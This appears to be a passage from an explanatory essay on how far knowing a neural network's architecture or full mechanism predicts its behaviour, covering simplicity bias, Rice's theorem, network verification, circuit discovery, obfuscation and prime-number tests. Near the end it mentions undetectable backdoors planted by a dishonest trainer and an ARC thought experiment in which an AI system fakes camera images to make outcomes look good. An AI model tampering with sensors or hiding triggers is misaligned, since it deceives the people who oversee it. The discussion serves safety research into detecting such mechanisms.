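Knowing the architecture can thus help us estimate how likely a trained network is to handle new inputs in each possible way. The training examples rule out every function that disagrees with them, and the relative probabilities of the others stay the same. Suppose that only two functions fit the examples, and that random weights produce the first a thousand times as often as the second. If training produces them in the same proportions, about one trained network in a thousand will compute the second function.

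Mingard and colleagues tested whether training does this. They trained networks from 1,000 random starting points and compared the complexity of the functions the networks learned with a prediction based on random weights. The prediction matched the main trends for simple and complex targets and for both strengths of bias. They found similar patterns in larger systems that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, but this evidence is weaker because they could not calculate the full prediction.

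The prediction also has to take account of the architecture and the length of training. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers learn functions that are less sensitive to single inputs than those learned by a common type of recurrent network. This helped the transformers when only a few inputs mattered, even if some of the training answers were wrong. The length of training matters because a network can change its method as it trains. The network trained on sums modulo 113 first memorised the answers and later calculated them. Someone who knew its architecture and training examples, but not when training stopped, could not have predicted its answers to new sums.

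### Whether this is Occam's razor

Mingard and colleagues call the bias an inbuilt Occam's razor, after the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation of the evidence. But "simple" can mean several things. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the network that did best on new examples had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the training data. Choosing the network with the fewest weights would therefore have been a mistake. The relevant simplicity here is the function's, and different measures of it disagree about cases such as parity. The architecture helps determine which functions are likely, as the choice of language does in Solomonoff's prior.

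The bias also helps only on problems that suit it. Suppose a network has learned 64 of the 128 answers, and every way of filling in the other 64 is equally likely to be the true one. Any method will then get half of those 64 right on average, even if it prefers simple functions. Mingard and colleagues accept this, and argue that networks succeed because real data have a simple structure that matches the networks' bias. This is plausible, but part of the evidence for it is that networks succeed, so it isn't an independent explanation of their success.

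Even on real problems, the simplest function that fits the examples may be a bad one. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network may learn to recognise grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems like vision are unlikely to have a trivial solution, because people have worked on them for so long. It proposes training a small network first and treating whatever that network learns easily as a possible shortcut. This is almost the opposite of Occam's razor, and it is sensible when the training examples differ from the situations where people will use the system.

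It is also uncertain how far the results apply to large language models. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of these models' success comes from biases that the training method adds to the bias of random weights. *Deep learning as program synthesis* is sympathetic to the idea that networks search for simple programs, but acknowledges that the known examples don't establish a consistent preference for simplicity.

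Finally, even a strong bias towards simple functions would not imply a simple mechanism. The experiments count how often random weights produce a given list of answers, regardless of how the weights produce it. A function may be common because many different settings of the weights produce it, some of them tidy and others as messy as the network that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull.

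## What does knowing the complete mechanism tell us about behaviour?

A complete mechanism specifies more than an architecture, which many different mechanisms can share. If the mechanism is deterministic, anyone can find its output for a given input by running it or following its steps on paper, provided the run finishes. But people usually want to know something more general, such as whether a program will ever delete the wrong file, and each run covers only one input.

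In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fourth power. A short program can look for a counterexample by going through d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, trying all smaller a, b and c, and stopping if a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. A schoolchild could follow every step, yet for more than two centuries no mathematician could have said whether the program would stop. Roger Frye found in 1988 that it stops at d = 422,481.

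### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. No program can solve it in every case, by an argument that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. If a program H could solve it, we could write another program, D, that reads the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it stops exactly if it doesn't stop, so H cannot exist.

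In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a far more general result. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning that input–output equivalent programs either all have the property or all lack it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof shows that if a program could always tell whether other programs have a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, it could also solve the halting problem. One such property is giving the right sum for every pair of numbers. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, we write a new program that receives two numbers, runs M on w, discards the result and then adds the numbers. If M stops on w, the new program is a slow but correct adder. If M runs for ever, the new program never answers.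 A program that could always recognise an adder could therefore tell whether M stops on w. The same argument works for any other property that a program which never answers would lack, if we replace the adding step with a program that has the property. If a program that never answers has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent a programmer from proving that a particular sorting program always sorts. It also doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction to delete files. A checker can still be useful if it is allowed to return "don't know". For example, a checker could approve only programs in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times. It would never approve a program that runs for ever, though it would fail to approve many programs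 that do stop.

Real machines also have limited memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with n states that has run for n steps without new input must have returned to an earlier state, so if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. In principle, an investigator could settle every question about the machine's behaviour by trying all the possibilities. But a device with 300 inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer testing a trillion settings per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁹.

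### Verifying neural networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. An early version used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which gave the right advice for each combination of distances, angles and speeds. To save memory, engineers replaced the table with 45 small trained networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Others had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a bad answer somewhere between the tested points.

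Each of these networks has 300 ReLU units, and each unit is off when its output is zero and on otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the output is a linear function of the input, and standard methods can quickly determine whether it can take a forbidden value. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues report that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Verification is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logical puzzles. For example, if each letter is 0 for false or 1 for true, the condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The unit max(0, c − a − b) therefore outputs 1 when the condition fails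 and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the outputs of one such unit per condition counts the failed conditions. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network can also add x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each letter x, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Checking whether the network can output 0 is then the same as checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

The result concerns the hardest networks of each size. The aircraft networks were not trained to encode a logical puzzle, and they turned out to be much easier. Katz and colleagues' search method lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one by one, and guesses whether a unit is "on" or "off" only if it keeps needing repair. Guessing about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

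The method took under eight hours of computing to prove that 42 of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" in a certain range of situations with another aircraft straight ahead. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the method ran out of time on four more. It also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table.

Later tools get much of their speed from calculating limits on each unit's output. Suppose a network computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove its output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit outputs at most 1, but that only limits the total to 2. If we treat positive and negative x separately, one unit outputs 0 in each case, so the total is at most 1. We can also prove this without splitting the cases, by using a straight line as the upper limit for each unit. Between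 −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2, so the total is at most 1.

The tool that won the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, combines limits of this kind with splitting where they are too loose. It can handle several architectures, including transformers. Eleven teams took part, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The time limits for a set of questions could total at most six hours, so a set of 100 allowed an average of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open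 problem.

The organisers also had trouble deciding what a network's output is. Computers round numbers, so two programs that apply the same weights in a different order can produce different outputs. If an input is very close to the boundary between two answers, the network's output may violate a rule in one program and satisfy it in the other. The organisers had to name one version of one program as the reference. A complete description of a mechanism therefore has to include how the arithmetic is done as well as the weights.

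Many verification questions are also narrower than they sound. A typical one is whether an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel of a particular photograph changes slightly. A verifier can't prove that a network recognises cows, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a cow.

### The cost of finding a circuit

If a small group of components, or circuit, carries out a task, an investigator who found it could predict some of the network's behaviour without searching all of it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find such circuits. One problem they studied is finding at most k neurons that give the network's output when all the others are removed. This is NP-complete even when the circuit has to work for only one input. If it has to work for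 every input, the problem is probably harder, because just checking a proposed circuit means searching through the inputs.

Keeping the network shallow or the circuit small doesn't remove the difficulty. He and colleagues could examine every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, but the model has nearly 800 trillion sets of ten. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no method is likely to avoid this kind of growth for all networks, and that approximate versions of the problem are also hard.

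The paper also describes an easier problem that is still useful. Suppose we remove a network's 1,000 neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must break a working circuit. We can find such a point in ten tests by testing the network with half the neurons gone, then halving the remaining range each time. This gives us a working circuit and one neuron it can't do without, but the circuit may contain hundreds of others it doesn't need.

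Removing neurons one at a time, until removing any other would change the behaviour, can also leave more neurons than necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that includes three units, one copying an input b and two copying an input a. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are on. The two copies of a cancel, so the output always equals b. Removing any single unit changes the behaviour, so the procedure keeps all three, even though removing both copies of a together would leave the behaviour unchanged.

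Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to look for circuits in small image networks. The usual method tests a circuit on sample images. Depending on the network, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found this way stayed close to the full network throughout a small region around the samples. All the circuits found with the verifier did, because it had proved that they would, and they were only slightly larger. Finding each one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the usual method.

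Verified circuits are thus possible for small networks, though Hadad and colleagues accept that current verifiers can't yet handle the largest models. Adolfi and colleagues allow that training might produce networks whose structure makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because the usual methods often find circuits that are larger than necessary or that fail on new inputs. This may partly reflect the methods, but it is a good reason not to expect the success with the aircraft networks to carry over to other networks. Even a perfect search might not give a single answer, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found many valid circuits in one tiny network.

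### The microprocessor experiment

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would explain a system that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles, and simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no one can do with the cells of a human brain.

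First they removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists learn from damage to the brain. More than 1,500 removals made no difference, and a similar number stopped all three games. Others stopped only one game, but it would be careless to infer that those transistors were specific to that game. Donkey Kong, for example, is a program in memory, and nothing in the chip is specific to it. Removing a transistor could stop only Donkey Kong if the transistor was needed for an instruction that the other two games didn't use.

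Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some brain cells respond to light, although these transistors had no direct role in producing brightness. The average activity of whole regions of the chip had rhythms resembling brain waves. A statistical method that looks for common patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches memory between reading and writing. None of the methods produced an engineer's description of the chip, which has small stores for numbers and a unit for arithmetic, and repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

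Critics replied that the same methods may work better on brains than on microprocessors. A chip performs one instruction after another on general-purpose parts, and losing a single transistor can stop it working. Brains have many cells that do similar work, and many of their regions specialise. Critics also objected to starting with video games. They said a good experimenter might instead have the chip add two numbers, then two others, and compare the recordings. Jonas and Kording accepted that brains and chips differ greatly, but thought that neuroscientists should try their methods on a system where they can check the answers.

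The objection about tasks is strong, because simple, controlled inputs might have revealed the arithmetic unit. But the experiment still shows that an investigator can have complete data about a mechanism, and even a perfect simulation of it, and still lack a description that predicts anything new. Jonas and Kording could have run a fourth game to see what it would do, but their "Donkey Kong transistors" would not have helped them predict it.

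### Obfuscation

Cryptographers have studied how much a designer can hide on purpose, which the 6502's designers were not trying to do. One of their strongest tools is indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator is an efficient, randomised program that rewrites a logic circuit as a different one with the same behaviour. Suppose two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, and a coin toss decides which one is obfuscated. The obfuscator is secure if no efficient observer who sees every gate and wire of both originals and the rewritten version can guess noticeably better than chance which original it came from.

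Moore's sealed machines show that such obfuscation is possible in principle, because someone who sees only the smallest parity machine can't tell whether it came from the four-state counter. One could likewise replace a logic circuit with the smallest circuit that has the same behaviour, but nobody knows how to find that circuit quickly. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai described an efficient obfuscator that is secure if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe. It is efficient in the theoretical sense but much too slow for everyday use.

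An engineer could therefore build insertion sort and Batcher's sorting network as logic circuits, add idle gates to the smaller one until they were the same size, and obfuscate one of them. An observer with full access to the obfuscated circuit would be no better at telling which algorithm it came from than someone who saw only sorted lists.

Access to a mechanism can still be useful. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that for some functions, every program that computes them reveals information that no efficient investigator could obtain by testing alone. The observer in the sorting example can also examine the rewritten circuit, which is a real mechanism, though its steps may resemble those of neither algorithm.

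The usual reply is that ordinary training does not deliberately obfuscate neural networks, and researchers have worked out how small networks add on a clock face. This is good reason to doubt that cryptographic results describe typical networks, but a network can be hard to understand even when nobody tried to make it so, as the one that learned to draw a skull was. The reply also fails if the trainer wants to hide something. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain simple kinds of network a dishonest trainer can plant a secret trigger that no efficient observer will detect, even with access to all the weights.

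### Predicting untested behaviour

Designers have to work this hard to hide something because ordinary mechanisms reveal a great deal. A tester could take decades to find the secret code of the 43-state parity machine, but someone with the table of states could read the code off in a minute by following the chain of 40 states that track it.

Knowing a mechanism also helps when tests can't reach the inputs that matter. Suppose two devices add numbers. One looks up each sum in a table of all the pairs from 0 to 999, and the other uses the school method of adding digit by digit. They agree on all million pairs, so no test within this range can tell them apart. The table has no entry for 1,000 + 1, so it may give an error or a default answer that is right only by luck. The school method keeps working as long as it has room for the digits. An investigator who knows which device is present can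 predict whether it will add larger numbers reliably without testing any of them. If nobody can ever enter a number above 999, the difference between the devices never affects their outputs.

The mechanism can also show where a procedure will fail. In its ordinary mode, the 6502 adds numbers of eight binary digits, which only go up to 255. It therefore gives the sum of 200 and 100 as 44, which is 300 − 256, and separately signals a carry. Someone who had tested only small sums would not expect this unless they also knew about the eight-digit limit. Likewise, anyone who can read the weight of the eleventh unit in the network that approximates x² can work out the network's output at 3, which no test between 0 and 1 could reveal.

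*Behavior versus structure* correctly notes that a system's internal structure determines all the ways it could act, and so the conditions in which it would act dangerously. But an investigator who knows the structure may still be unable to work out those conditions, as Rice's theorem and the hardness results show. The adding devices are easy to predict because a short description covers everything they do. For large neural networks, Barez and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current interpretation methods can catch the most serious failures.

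### Two reasons for the same prediction

The examples so far compare two devices, but a single system can also reach the same output for two different reasons. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after each possible action, then chooses an action whose predicted result looks good. The cameras might show smiling people because the people are happy, or because the action would feed false pictures to the cameras. If faking the pictures is easier than making people happy, the system may choose to fake them.

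ARC hopes to prevent this by looking inside the system. A predicted picture can look coherent because the world is coherent or because someone designed a false picture to look that way. The system probably produces these two predictions by different mechanisms, so a method that detected unusual mechanisms could flag the false picture even if nobody could tell by looking at it. Obfuscation doesn't settle whether such a method exists, because it hides which of two programs an engineer started with, whereas ARC wants to know which of two mechanisms within one program produced a particular answer.

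ARC's closest thing to a counterexample comes from prime numbers. Fermat's test checks whether a number n is prime by multiplying together n copies of a random smaller number a and dividing the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 is not prime. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a. A number n passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it by coincidence, since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

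Numbers like 561, called Carmichael numbers, are rare. There are 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so someone who tested random numbers would probably conclude that every number that passes is prime. But searching for a number that passes and also has some other property can find the exceptions. For example, any multiple of 3 larger than 3 that passes for all a is a Carmichael number. In ARC's analogy, the primes are the actions that make people happy and the Carmichael numbers are the ones that fake the pictures. A system that searches hard for predictions that look good may find the rare cases where they are false.

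Better tests exist, so primes are not a real counterexample. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, also checks square roots of 1. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is an extra square root of 1, and 561 can't be prime.

ARC's post reports no known case where two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient method can tell them apart. It still puts the chance at only about 20 per cent that a precise version of the claim "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One reason is that the claim covers every possible computation, so not having found a counterexample is weak evidence for it. Another is that a good test may exist but be hard to find. Mathematicians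 knew Fermat's primality test for centuries before they found efficient tests like Miller–Rabin in the 1970s, and a training process that discovered Fermat's test might never discover Miller–Rabin.

If no efficient method can tell the two mechanisms apart, better interpretability tools won't help. Training the system to answer questions honestly won't help either, because training can't produce a method that doesn't exist. ARC considers making the sensors so numerous and robust that faking their readings would be harder than doing the job properly. The post describes depending on this as frightening, because the most capable systems would still in a sense "want" to tamper, and only the defenders' physical advantage would stop them.

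ARC also suggests that this situation may be too strange to arise, because a system that couldn't distinguish real people from false pictures would understand very little about what people are. Unlike the fact that a number is prime, which has little structure behind it, a person in a room leaves traces in everything nearby. A system that predicts those traces in detail may have to represent the person separately from the picture. The post offers this argument only as a direction for research, and nobody has yet turned it into a proof.
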